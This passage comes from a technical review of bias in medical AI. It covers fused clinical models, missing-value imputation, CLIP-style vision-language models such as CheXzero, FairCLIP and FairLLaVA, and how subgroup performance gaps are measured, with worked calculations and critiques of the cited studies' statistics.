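In the second dataset, the shares of patients flagged and the true positive rates both rose, which the researchers count as a gain in fairness. But rates can rise in every group without the gaps between groups narrowing. With vital signs alone, the model found 69.4% of the White patients who needed intensive care and 56.5% of the non-White patients. The researchers describe the disparities as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with this gap of 13 percentage points.

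The X-ray results show that a useless model can look fair. The model that used only X-rays had an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than guessing, and predicted admission for nearly everyone. Its true positive rates were therefore almost equal, at 99.9% for White patients and 100% for non-White patients. The poor AUROC is probably due more to the method than to X-rays themselves, because a small vision-language model trained on fewer than 4,000 images first turned each X-ray into a report.

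To study missing data, the researchers hid data types at random from the trained models. Performance and fairness both declined, even when only one or two of the less important data types were missing, which suggests that a fused model can be fragile. But random hiding affects all groups equally, whereas in a hospital, uninsured patients may be more likely to lack a scan. A more realistic test would hide scans from, for example, 10% of insured patients and 40% of uninsured ones.

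The groups were also crude. "Non-White" combines Black, Asian and other patients, so gains for one could cancel out losses for another.

### A gap that narrowed from both sides

*Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to provide strong evidence that fusion makes a model fairer. Its model distinguishes two kinds of heart failure that need different treatment. In HFrEF, the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat, while in HFpEF that share is normal but the heart does not relax properly. Doctors usually tell them apart with a heart ultrasound, but access to that is uneven, whereas X-rays are cheap and widely available.

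The study used 3,853 X-rays from MIMIC, all of hospital patients with fluid in their lungs. The researchers trained a network on the X-rays and added slightly rotated and stretched copies to make the network more robust. They then averaged its predictions with those of a second model, which used age, sex, race and other illnesses such as diabetes. They repeated the fusion without race. The table gives AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

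| Patients | X-ray only | Fused, with race | Fused, without race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.654 (0.594–0.712) | 0.758 (0.708–0.806) | 0.694 (0.637–0.746) |
| Black | 0.777 (0.635–0.886) | 0.712 (0.557–0.843) | 0.740 (0.596–0.869) |
| White | 0.647 (0.579–0.717) | 0.736 (0.673–0.796) | 0.682 (0.617–0.747) |
| Black–White gap | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.058 |

Before fusion, AUROC was 0.130 higher for Black patients than for White patients, but after fusion it was 0.024 lower. It rose by 0.089 for White patients and fell by 0.065 for Black patients, so the gap shrank partly because the model performed worse for Black patients.

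Even this is uncertain, because the test set contained only 50 Black patients, compared with 243 White patients. The intervals for Black patients before and after fusion overlap almost completely, so the model may have become worse for them, stayed the same or improved.

Shu and colleagues point out that removing race lowered overall AUROC and more than doubled the gap, from 0.024 to 0.058. The figures for each group weaken this as an argument for including race. Without race, AUROC rose for Black patients and fell sharply for White patients, from 0.736 to 0.682. The fall is odd because race is the same for all White patients, so including it could help rank them only by changing how the model used their other details. Some of the difference may well be chance.

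AUROC also doesn't reflect a large gap in sensitivity between the sexes. After fusion, AUROC was almost equal for women (0.730) and men (0.724), but sensitivity at the 50% threshold was 93.8% for women and 67.2% for men. This gap was slightly wider than with X-rays alone (86.7% and 62.7%). Patients up to 65 already had a higher AUROC than those aged 65 to 80, and the difference grew from 0.163 to 0.193 after fusion.

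The study is good evidence that adding records improved the model overall, but weak evidence that fusion made it fairer by race. The diagnoses came from hospital billing codes, so the study also doesn't show whether the model's predictions would match ultrasound results.

Small groups make other comparisons of fusion designs hard to interpret too. *MoMA* (2025) compares several models that grade the severity of chest injuries, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. An existing vision-language model scored 0.807 for White patients and 0.763 for non-White patients. The new design scored higher for both groups, at 0.840 and 0.861, and appeared to reverse the gap. But the interval for non-White patients ran from 0.785 to 0.931, so the gap could be in either direction.

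### Intersectional gaps in fused models

Comparing groups by one attribute at a time can miss a gap that affects people who belong to two groups. Sampath, Mohammad and Ramachandranpillai (2024), in *Fairness at Every Intersection*, studied a fused model that predicted hospital admission in MIMIC-Eye. The model predicted admission for 70.2% of men and 70.3% of women, but the gaps were larger when groups were defined by both sex and race.

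| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 69.7% | 71.9% |
| Black | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Asian | 63.8% | 51.1% |

The model's true positive rate was at least 99.5% in every subgroup, so it identified almost everyone the hospital had admitted. The lower figure for Asian women must therefore come from fewer recorded admissions, fewer false alarms or both, and is not evidence that the model unfairly denied them beds. These data cannot establish whether the hospital should have admitted more of them.

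The researchers also compared two ways of making the shares more equal. A standard method changes the predictions the model is least certain about. It lowered the share for Asian patients from 57.5% to 46.8%. It also lowered the shares for men and women to 61%, a clear case of levelling down.

Their own method trains a separate model on each pair of subgroups, such as Black women and White men, and combines the predictions of the models relevant to each patient. It raised the share for Asian patients to 60.1% but left Asian women, the subgroup with the lowest figure, at 51.0% and Asian men at 63.8%. These figures cannot all come from the same set of predictions, so the gain presumably appeared only when the method grouped patients by race alone.

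### Giving fairer data types more weight

If some data types produce larger gaps than others, developers could give those types less influence. Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, using data from 33,721 patients in MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive care records from the same Boston hospital. Their model combined demographics, structured records such as laboratory values, and clinical notes.

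FAME measures how far each group's error rate is from the overall rate:

disparity = (group's error rate − overall error rate) / max(overall error rate, 1 − overall error rate)

If the overall error rate is 10% and one group's is 19%, that group's disparity is 0.09 / 0.90, or 0.10. The method squares the disparities before combining them so that high and low error rates do not cancel out. It does this for age, ethnicity and insurance, then averages the results to get one score for each data type.

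After each round of training, FAME updates the weights:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (largest score − this data type's score)

Suppose demographics, structured records and notes each start with a weight of one third, and their scores are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. After the update and rescaling to add up to one, the weights are 32.4%, 33.3% and 34.3%. Over many rounds, the least equal data type loses influence. The full model also penalises disparity directly during training and learns how much to use each feature.

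The table compares four versions on two tasks. The last two columns give the combined disparity score and the average difference in true and false positive rates, and lower is better for both.

| Task | Model | AUROC | Disparity score | Difference in error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in intensive care | Equal weights | 0.93 | 1.39% | 6.91% |
| | Reweighting without feature selection | 0.92 | 1.66% | 7.00% |
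| | Full FAME | 0.94 | 0.44% | 4.25% |
| | No demographics | 0.90 | 0.79% | 5.80% |
| Mechanical ventilation | Equal weights | 0.83 | 3.11% | 6.93% |
| | Reweighting without feature selection | 0.88 | 4.96% | 7.17% |
| | Full FAME | 0.84 | 2.77% | 0.55% |
| | No demographics | 0.78 | 1.29% | 2.58% |

The full method did well on most measures, but the reweighting may not be the reason. Without feature selection, the reweighted model was slightly less fair on both tasks than one with equal weights, possibly because FAME scores each data type with a small prediction layer that is never trained. An untrained layer's errors may be a poor guide to how fair that data type would be in a working model.

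On a third task, predicting a long stay from the first day's data, FAME reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00. This implausible score suggests that the inputs contained information about the outcome, so the near-zero disparity is not good evidence either. Hooman and colleagues used only one dataset and no images.

### Balancing how fast the networks learn

MultiFair addresses crowding out by changing how much each network learns at each training step. Training normally adjusts a network's settings in proportion to a gradient, which measures how a small change in those settings would affect the error. MultiFair multiplies this gradient by two factors.

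The first factor depends on how much each data type's AUROC has just changed. Suppose it changed by 0.03 for photographs and 0.01 for notes. With the researchers' setting of 1.2, the factors are:

Photographs: 1.2 × 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.3

Notes: 1.2 × 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.9

The note network therefore gets a larger boost. However, the rule does not distinguish a network that is learning slowly from one that has finished learning, because both change little.

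The other factor depends on the patients in each training batch. Suppose a network's AUROC is 0.82 for women and 0.86 for men. With the settings used for one of the datasets, each woman is weighted 1.2 and each man 0.8. A batch with 60% women gets a factor of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, and one with 40% women gets 0.96. The network therefore learns slightly more from batches with more patients from the group with the lower AUROC. MultiFair also adds a direct penalty for differences in AUROC, and it applies both the factor and the penalty only when the gap exceeds a set limit.

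Zubair and colleagues compared MultiFair with an earlier method that balances data types but ignores patient groups. On a dataset with two kinds of retinal scan, MultiFair raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.832 for Black patients and from 0.852 to 0.860 for White patients, while AUROC for Asian patients slipped from 0.891 to 0.890. The gap between the highest and lowest groups narrowed from 0.068 to 0.059. This improvement is modest, but it came mostly from better results for Black patients rather than from levelling down.

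Both parts of the method seem to matter. With only the fairness part, AUROC was about 0.77 for both men and women, compared with 0.88 for men and 0.84 for women in the full model. With only the balancing part, the gap between the sexes was 6 to 7 points.

MultiFair's results are weaker at a fixed threshold. On the retinal scans, the racial difference in error rates was 14.5 points with MultiFair and 7.0 with another fairness method, which had a lower AUROC for every racial group. Zubair and colleagues explain that MultiFair is designed to equalise AUROC, not decisions at a threshold. They also trained separate models for sex and race, so the method does not yet protect intersectional subgroups.

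The MultiFair experiments included a test with missing data, using chest X-rays from CheXpert. About 83% of the examples had only a front view, while the rest also had a side view. MultiFair had the highest AUROC of the methods compared, at 0.805 for men and 0.809 for women. But the method does not assume that one group lacks side views more often, so it does not specifically address unequal access.

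### Filling in missing values

When a value such as a blood result is missing, developers often fill in an estimate, which is called imputation. The simplest method uses the average of all recorded values. A common refinement uses the average for the patient's own group, with the aim of being fairer because groups may differ. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that this can make the estimates worse for the group it is meant to help.

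Suppose a clinic weighs patients from one minority group only when they look underweight. The members it weighs average 50 kg, and those it doesn't weigh average 68 kg. The average of all weights recorded at the clinic is 72 kg. Filling in the missing weights with the group's recorded average would make them 18 kg too low on average, while using the clinic's overall average would make them only 4 kg too high.

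More generally, when every missing value gets the same estimate:

average squared error = (estimate − true average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

The variance is the same whichever estimate developers choose, so the better estimate is the one closer to the true average of the missing values. If patients in a group lack a test at random, perhaps because the clinic's only machine was often broken, the group average is better. If doctors test only patients who look unusual, the overall average may be better. Developers can't tell from the records alone which average is closer, because nobody knows the missing values.

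To see how this affects predictions, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 100,000 patients from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority. The illness was equally common in both groups but looked different in each. They removed some values in three ways, one for each of the reasons above, and tried five methods of handling the missing values. Some of these methods used MICE, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data and repeats this several times to reflect the uncertainty.

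| Why values were missing | Method with the smallest AUROC gap |
| --- | --- |
| Limited access to care | Group average |
| Guidelines based on other patients | MICE without group membership |
| Doctors' expectations | MICE with group membership and a marker for missing values |

All the methods had similar overall AUROC, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen little reason to prefer one. But when access to care was limited, switching between the overall average and the group average changed the minority's AUROC by more than 0.1. This hardly affected the overall AUROC because the minority made up only 1% of patients.

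Marking missing values helped when the values were missing because of doctors' expectations, but harmed the minority when limited access was the cause. This fits the earlier point about scans, since a missing test is a useful sign of health only if doctors chose not to order it.

These simulations show that imputing by group is not always fairer, but they used two variables and a simple model, so they cannot identify the best method for a real hospital. Jeanselme and colleagues also found that the choice of method affected groups differently in MIMIC-III. They recommend that researchers state why they think values are missing, try several methods and compare the results for each group.

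## Bias in models trained on paired images and reports

The fused models in the previous section learn from labels such as billing codes or recorded deaths. Vision-language models learn from reports instead, which could avoid some labelling errors. Audits still find gaps between patient groups, most consistently by age, and researchers disagree about whether developers can remove these gaps after the main training.

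Many of these models build on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Developers often adapt it to medicine by training it further on medical images and text.

### How training can push similar patients apart

Contrastive training works on a small batch of patients at a time. For each X-ray, the model has to pick the right report from the batch. If s(i, j) is the scaled similarity between X-ray i and report j, the loss for X-ray i is:

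loss(i) = −log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct report, so the loss falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The model also learns to pick the correct X-ray for each report, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

Suppose patients A and B both have fluid around the lungs and patient C does not. Early in training, A's X-ray might compare with the three reports like this:

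| Report | Similarity to A's X-ray | Probability | Effect of the next training step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's (fluid) | 2 | 47% | Pull closer, strength 0.53 |
| B's (fluid) | 2 | 47% | Push away, strength 0.47 |
| C's (no fluid) | 0 | 6% | Push away, strength 0.06 |

Training pushes an X-ray away from each unmatched report in proportion to the probability the model gives that report. It therefore pushes A's X-ray away from B's report seven times as hard as from C's, although A and B have the same disease. Researchers call B's report a false negative because training counts it as a mismatch even though it fits A's X-ray. The term does not refer to a missed diagnosis here.

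False negatives are common when many patients share a disease. Luo and colleagues (2024) used batches of 32 for *FairCLIP*, a model that detects glaucoma. If 16 patients in a batch have glaucoma, training pushes each one's eye image away from 15 other reports of glaucoma. The models still learn because the correct pairs pull images of a disease towards the words for it. But training also encourages the model to use any detail that distinguishes patients with the same disease, which could include signs of age or sex if the wording of the reports reflects them.

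### Do false negatives harm minorities more?

Developers often use a language model to shorten clinical notes because CLIP can read only 77 tokens (words or parts of words). In their review, *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) say that the "under-summarized" records belong disproportionately to minority patients, so the resulting false negatives affect those patients most.

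The source they cite does not show this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, warn that summaries can contain errors, but they don't compare summary quality or the number of false negatives between groups. A bad summary also causes a different problem, a mismatch between a patient's image and their own report, whereas false negatives occur even when every report is perfect.

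The number of false negatives a patient faces depends on how many others in the batch have the same disease, so patients with common diseases face the most. Nothing in the loss itself depends on whether a patient belongs to a minority. The evidence on language is a little more direct. Mehda and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues in which a model placed Spanish reports far from English reports with the same clinical meaning. The claim about race is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. A good test would be to retrain a model without the false negatives and check whether the gaps between groups narrow.

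### The CheXzero audit

In a 2025 study of vision-language models, Yang and colleagues audited CheXzero, which was built by training CLIP further on MIMIC's X-rays and reports. They tested its zero-shot predictions on MIMIC, CheXpert, the NIH collection, PadChest and VinDr, a set of 5,323 X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam.

The researchers first compared the model with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert X-rays. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, 0.919 for lung opacity (a hazy or white area) and 0.917 for a widened central chest. But for all three findings, its miss rates differed more than the radiologists' did between women and men, people over 80 and people aged 18 to 40, White and Black patients, and White men and Black women.

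The p-values for these differences are very small, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for a widened central chest, even though the test set has only 666 X-rays. About 36 of those show Black patients if the test set has the same racial mix as the rest of CheXpert. The p-values come from a rank-sum test, which compares two lists of numbers. The only long lists the study describes are its 1,000 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing X-rays at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculating the gap. The rank-sum test therefore very probably compared 1,000 recalculated gaps for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists.

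A p-value from such a test depends on how many samples the computer draws. With 10,000 samples instead of 1,000, the p-value for race would fall from about 10⁻⁹² to about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ with no added patients. If the test did compare two lists of 1,000, readers can calculate from each p-value how often a gap drawn from the model's list would be larger than one drawn from the radiologists' list.

| Groups compared | Reported p-value | Model's gap larger |
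| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 81% of the time |
| Over 80 and 18 to 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰³ | 78% |
| White and Black patients | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹³ | 76% |
| White men and Black women | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ | 90% |

This calculation is rough because it treats the two lists as independent, although both come from the same patients. Still, 76% is far from certain. The model's gaps were larger than the radiologists' in this sample, but the p-values provide almost no evidence about whether that would hold for other patients.

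The results on MIMIC come from far more X-rays (357,167). CheXzero wrongly labelled ill patients "no finding" more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rates were higher still for some intersectional subgroups, such as Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC, so its training data probably included many of these X-rays.

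Groups with more underdiagnosis also tended to have less overdiagnosis, as expected if the model assigns some groups lower risks and the same threshold is applied to everyone. Even a perfectly calibrated model can miss more disease in a group where disease is rarer, as in the earlier example of fluid in older and younger patients. That could explain part of the age gap, since younger patients are healthier on average. It is a less obvious explanation for the gaps by race and sex.

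The researchers tested the model on 39,053 PadChest X-rays that physicians had labelled by hand. They looked at 48 findings that had more than 100 cases each and that the model could detect reasonably well (an AUROC of at least 0.7). Miss rates differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 findings.

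The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is implausibly narrow for 102 cases, because if half were women, it should extend more than 10 points in each direction. For a finding this rare, a 5-point gap could easily arise by chance. The largest age gap was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the neck, which means the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. There were 163 cases across all ages, so at least one of the two groups was probably tiny. The age pattern is harder to dismiss than any single figure because it appeared in 45 of 48 findings.

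The audit also used 480 MIMIC X-rays to test how well CheXzero's features reveal a patient's group. A simple model trained on the features recognised women with an AUROC of 0.92, people aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the software because it learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no training for the task. As explained in the earlier section on detecting race, a model can encode a characteristic without using it to diagnose.

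These findings do not establish that learning from reports is worse than learning from labels. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional network that was trained on disease labels and was about equally accurate. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC patients it had not seen in training, while the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets.

Other models of this kind show a similar age pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them, including CheXzero, on 8,950 MIMIC X-rays. Performance varied with age but was more even across sex and race. Asian patients were the exception, with results sometimes better and sometimes worse than those of other groups, probably because there were few cases. Racial disparities may have appeared milder partly because the study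 did not compare miss rates at a threshold.

### The INSPECT audit

*A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* (2026) examined three newer models, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP. It used INSPECT, a dataset that pairs CT scans of the lung arteries with patients' health records. The tasks were to detect blood clots in the lungs and predict seven later outcomes. The researchers kept the image networks frozen and used their features to make the predictions.

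All three were worse at detecting clots than the benchmark's existing network, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.684 compared with 0.721. They missed 63% to 80% of cases in patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% in patients aged 75 to 90. This age gap was larger than those for race and sex and appeared in all eight tasks.

A single threshold for all ages could produce only part of this gap. For the younger patients, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP had an AUROC of 0.508, which is barely better than guessing, so no change of threshold could make those predictions useful.

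Developers could easily overlook this problem. *MedImageInsight* (2024) checked fairness on a different task and put everyone aged 60 or under in one group. The average for that group could hide a weakness limited to people under 40.

Adding health records would not have helped much either. A companion study, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, found that the records raised AUROC by at most 0.003 over the scan alone, except when BiomedCLIP predicted readmission, where the gain was 0.017. The study concludes that fusion cannot make up for weak image features, but this is too general, because adding records to scans helped a great deal in RadFusion, the earlier study of lung clots.

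Adversarial removal targeting age gave the audit's most encouraging result. It cut MedImageInsight's age gap from 0.333 to 0.069 while lowering AUROC by only 0.011, and it was the only method tested that narrowed gaps without a substantial loss of AUROC. Some of the narrowing could still be levelling down, so a hospital would need the miss rate for each age group before relying on the method.

### Can fine-tuning remove bias from pretraining?

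Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from image–text pairs. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task with a smaller dataset. Mehda and colleagues conclude that the most damaging bias enters during pretraining and "cannot be removed afterward", though elsewhere in the same review they more cautiously call this a strong hypothesis based on a small set of models. If they are right, a hospital that downloads a biased model can do little about it, because few hospitals can afford to repeat the pretraining.

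The study behind the claim is *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2025). It tested CLIP and three medical versions of it, GLoRIA, MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, on about 1,200 NIH X-rays. There were 200 X-rays for each of six findings, balanced by sex and by age (under 60 or older). The researchers adapted the models in four ways:

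- **Linear probing** trains only a new final layer.
- **A multilayer perceptron** adds one more layer to that.
- **LoRA** leaves the original network frozen and trains small additions to its layers.
- **Full fine-tuning** retrains the whole image network.

All four methods raised accuracy, and the best model went from 49.4% to 59.6%. The study reports fairness before fine-tuning and after full fine-tuning. GLoRIA became fairer, as the difference in its error rates between the sexes fell from 2.9% to 1.4%. The other models became less fair. For MedCLIP, the same difference rose from 2.3% to 6.8%, and the difference between age groups rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. Mehda and colleagues say in their summary that gaps held or widened under every method, which omits GLoRIA's improvement.

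These results only weakly support the claim. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 20 X-rays per sex for each finding, so a single X-ray could change a detection rate by 5 percentage points. The study did not look at race. The team's hardware also could not handle full fine-tuning of CLIP's own image network, so they substituted a network pretrained on ordinary labelled photographs, and that comparison therefore provides no evidence about what CLIP had learned.

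The pattern also doesn't fit the conclusion very well. If a gap grows from 2.3% to 6.8% during fine-tuning, most of it did not appear in the model's predictions after pretraining. It seems more likely that fine-tuning created or exposed the problem. None of the four methods was designed to reduce the gaps, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about methods that are.

The claim that bias from pretraining "cannot be removed" goes well beyond the evidence. Sourget and colleagues cite a pneumonia study by Fay and colleagues in which MedImageInsight was less biased after LoRA than in zero-shot use. In the INSPECT audit, researchers narrowed the same model's age gap while keeping its image network frozen. Pretraining probably does matter, since Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) found in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* that pretraining on medical images improved overall performance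 but reduced fairness somewhat. To settle the question, researchers would have to pretrain the same network on biased and unbiased data, fine-tune both versions in the same way and compare the remaining gaps.

### FairCLIP

FairCLIP adds a fairness penalty to contrastive training. Luo and colleagues developed it with Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 patients, each with a retinal image and a clinical note that GPT-4 summarised. The dataset records race, sex, ethnicity and preferred language. Of the patients, 7,690 are White, 1,491 are Black and 819 are Asian, but only 4% are Hispanic and 1.7% prefer Spanish.

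The method looks at how similar each patient's image is to that patient's own note. If these scores tend to be higher for White patients than for Black patients, the penalty pushes the two sets of scores together:

FairCLIP loss = contrastive loss + λ × Σ (distance between one group's scores and everyone's scores)

The sum covers all the groups, such as Asian, Black and White patients, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The distance is the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to rearrange one set of scores into the other.

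Luo and colleagues reported that FairCLIP made glaucoma detection both fairer and more accurate. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not confirm this. They ran the official code three times for each attribute and compared the results with those from CLIP fine-tuned on the same data without FairCLIP's penalty. The error-rate columns give the difference between groups in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

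| Attribute in the penalty | AUROC, no penalty | AUROC, FairCLIP | Error-rate difference, no penalty | Error-rate difference, FairCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0.701 | 0.663 | 12.1 | 14.9 |
| Sex | 0.701 | 0.657 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Ethnicity | 0.701 | 0.653 | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| Language | 0.701 | 0.642 | 17.4 | 9.3 |

FairCLIP was less accurate in every case. It appeared fairer by ethnicity and language, but the results varied so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance. Even if the improvement for language is real, it is a poor kind of fairness, because AUROC fell for both groups, from 0.703 to 0.644 for English speakers and from 0.628 to 0.509, barely better than guessing, for Spanish speakers.

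Bakker and colleagues found that the official code calculated the similarity scores differently from the paper. It also used the test set to choose the best version of the model, which tends to inflate results. Their corrected version did not reliably improve on ordinary fine-tuning either.

The penalty reduced the distance for Black patients from about 12,000 to 31, as intended. But it equalises how well images match their notes across groups, not how well the model detects glaucoma. Images from two groups could match their notes equally well because the notes mention age or other eye conditions, while the model still recognises glaucoma better in one group.

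Bansal and colleagues' Robust FairCLIP keeps the penalty and gives less weight to batches with an unusually high or low loss, which may contain faulty summaries. It reached an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.637 for their CLIP baseline. But Bakker and colleagues got 0.701 from ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty and weighting may have contributed little. AUROC rose from 0.639 to 0.714 for non-Hispanic patients and stayed at 0.566 for Hispanic patients, which doubled the gap.

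Later methods change the networks as well as the loss. According to *FairEnc* (2026), one such method, FairMoE, sends data through specialised parts of the image and text networks but does not guarantee fairer results.

### FairLLaVA

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) addressed models that write X-ray reports, where a gap means less accurate reports for some groups. They combined BiomedCLIP's image network with a language model, froze both, and trained a small connecting network and LoRA additions to the language model.

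As in adversarial removal, a small classifier learns to predict the patient's age group, sex and race from the language model's internal features, and a penalty trains the rest of the system to make that harder. For each patient, the penalty is

log(probability of the patient's true group, given the patient's own features) − average log(probability of that same group, given other patients' features)

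If the classifier gives a 90% probability of "female" from a woman's own features and 50% from everyone else's, the penalty is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or 0.59. It falls to zero when her own features predict her sex no better than another patient's do.

The next table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, an existing report-writing model, on MIMIC. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and their locations match the radiologist's report, and GREEN uses a language model to count clinically significant errors. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The gaps are between the best- and worst-served groups and come from Bhosale and colleagues' supplementary results.

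| Measure | LLaVA-Rad | FairLLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RadGraph-F1, all patients | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Race gap | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Age gap | 20.0 | 5.6 |
| Sex gap | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GREEN, all patients | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| Race gap | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Age gap | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Sex gap | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Five of the six gaps narrowed and quality fell slightly, but the racial gap in GREEN widened. On PadChest, quality rose very slightly and the gaps hardly changed. For example, the age gap in GREEN fell from 31.5 to 30.5.

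The paper's headline results look much better than this because they use an "equity-scaled" score, which divides overall quality by one plus the gap. With scores out of 100, reducing a gap from one point to zero raises the equity-scaled score as much as doubling the quality of every report. The ranking can also depend on the units. For RadGraph-F1 and race, FairLLaVA scores 6.3 and LLaVA-Rad 4.1, but if the same results are written as fractions of 1, LLaVA-Rad is ahead, with 0.281 to FairLLaVA's 0.276.

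Some groups were also small. Of 2,000 test reports, 87 came from patients under 45, 77 from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps and scores vary widely when they resample the data. The large drop in the RadGraph-F1 age gap is promising, but it needs confirming with more young patients.

If its results hold up, FairLLaVA would be another case of developers narrowing a gap without repeating the pretraining, since BiomedCLIP's image network never changed. The method may be sensitive to how it is implemented, though. When the researchers used a similar approach with a classifier trained in advance, the overall GREEN score fell to 9.4. Training with FairLLaVA also requires each patient's age, sex and race. Bhosale and colleagues suggest predicting missing entries from the X-rays, which would mean using guesses about patients' race to train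 a model to be fair.

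## How a subgroup gap is measured, and how small groups mislead

Many of the gaps described so far were measured on small groups, such as the 51 reports from Hispanic patients in the FairLLaVA test. A gap measured on so few reports may be mostly due to chance, and an audit that small can easily miss a real gap. The strength of an audit's evidence depends on how many ill patients each group contains and on choices the auditors make before they see any results.

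*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why auditors measure each group separately. If a system is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, its overall accuracy is still 90%.

### Decision, groups and labels

An audit starts by identifying the decision the model informs and the harm each kind of error does. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *KAISEN* compares groups by the share of cases missed, because each hour's delay in treating septic shock is associated with a drop in survival of about 7.6%. It also holds the alarm rate fixed, since nurses who get too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

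Auditors then choose the groups. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. A confirmatory audit might test whether a model misses heart failure more often in women on Medicaid than in other patients. The audit would have to account for other factors that affect performance, such as age or the type of X-ray machine. This is so hard that Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations exploratory.

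Software can also search for groups that a model performs poorly for, as Neher and Wolfson (2026) do in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. It may find a group that nobody thought to check. But a group selected for its poor results will usually look worse than it is, so auditors need to measure the gap again in new patients.

Errors in the reference labels, which auditors treat as the truth, can hide a gap completely. In the earlier clinic example, doctors recorded heart failure in 80 of 100 ill men but only 50 of 100 ill women. Suppose a model flags 64 of the 80 recorded men and 40 of the 50 recorded women, so its measured miss rate is 20% for both sexes. If it also flags 4 of the 20 men and 10 of the 50 women whose heart failure doctors did not record, its true miss rates are 32% for men and 50% for women. The audit would count those 14 correct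 flags as false alarms.

### Threshold and metric

The review *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025) found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies. Many of these metrics depend on a decision threshold, and many lack clear clinical validation, according to *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, an article about a later version of the review.

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) shows the value of setting limits on subgroup gaps in advance and the weakness of choosing a risk threshold on purely statistical grounds. Its audit of 62,285 MIMIC-IV cases allowed gaps of up to 0.05 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in miss rate. The largest gaps were 0.030 and 3.4 points, so the model passed, but it missed about 39% of readmissions in every racial group. The threshold, a predicted risk of 22.85%, was chosen by maximising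 Youden's J, which gives missed readmissions no extra weight. A hospital that wanted to miss fewer readmissions would need a lower threshold, and the gaps might be different at that threshold.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Researchers at the University of Cambridge propose calculating net benefit for each group. At a threshold t, it is:

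net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

In the example from the first section, two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, but the model gives the second group half the risks it gives the first. AUROC is 0.825 in both groups. At a 30% threshold, the model finds 36 ill patients in the first group with 24 false alarms, and 24 in the second with 6 false alarms. Net benefit subtracts 0.43 of a found case for each false alarm, which gives 25.7 per 100 patients in the first group and 21.4 in the second. It therefore shows a gap that AUROC does not. Net benefit is harder to compare between groups with different amounts of disease, because its maximum possible value is higher in the group with more illness.

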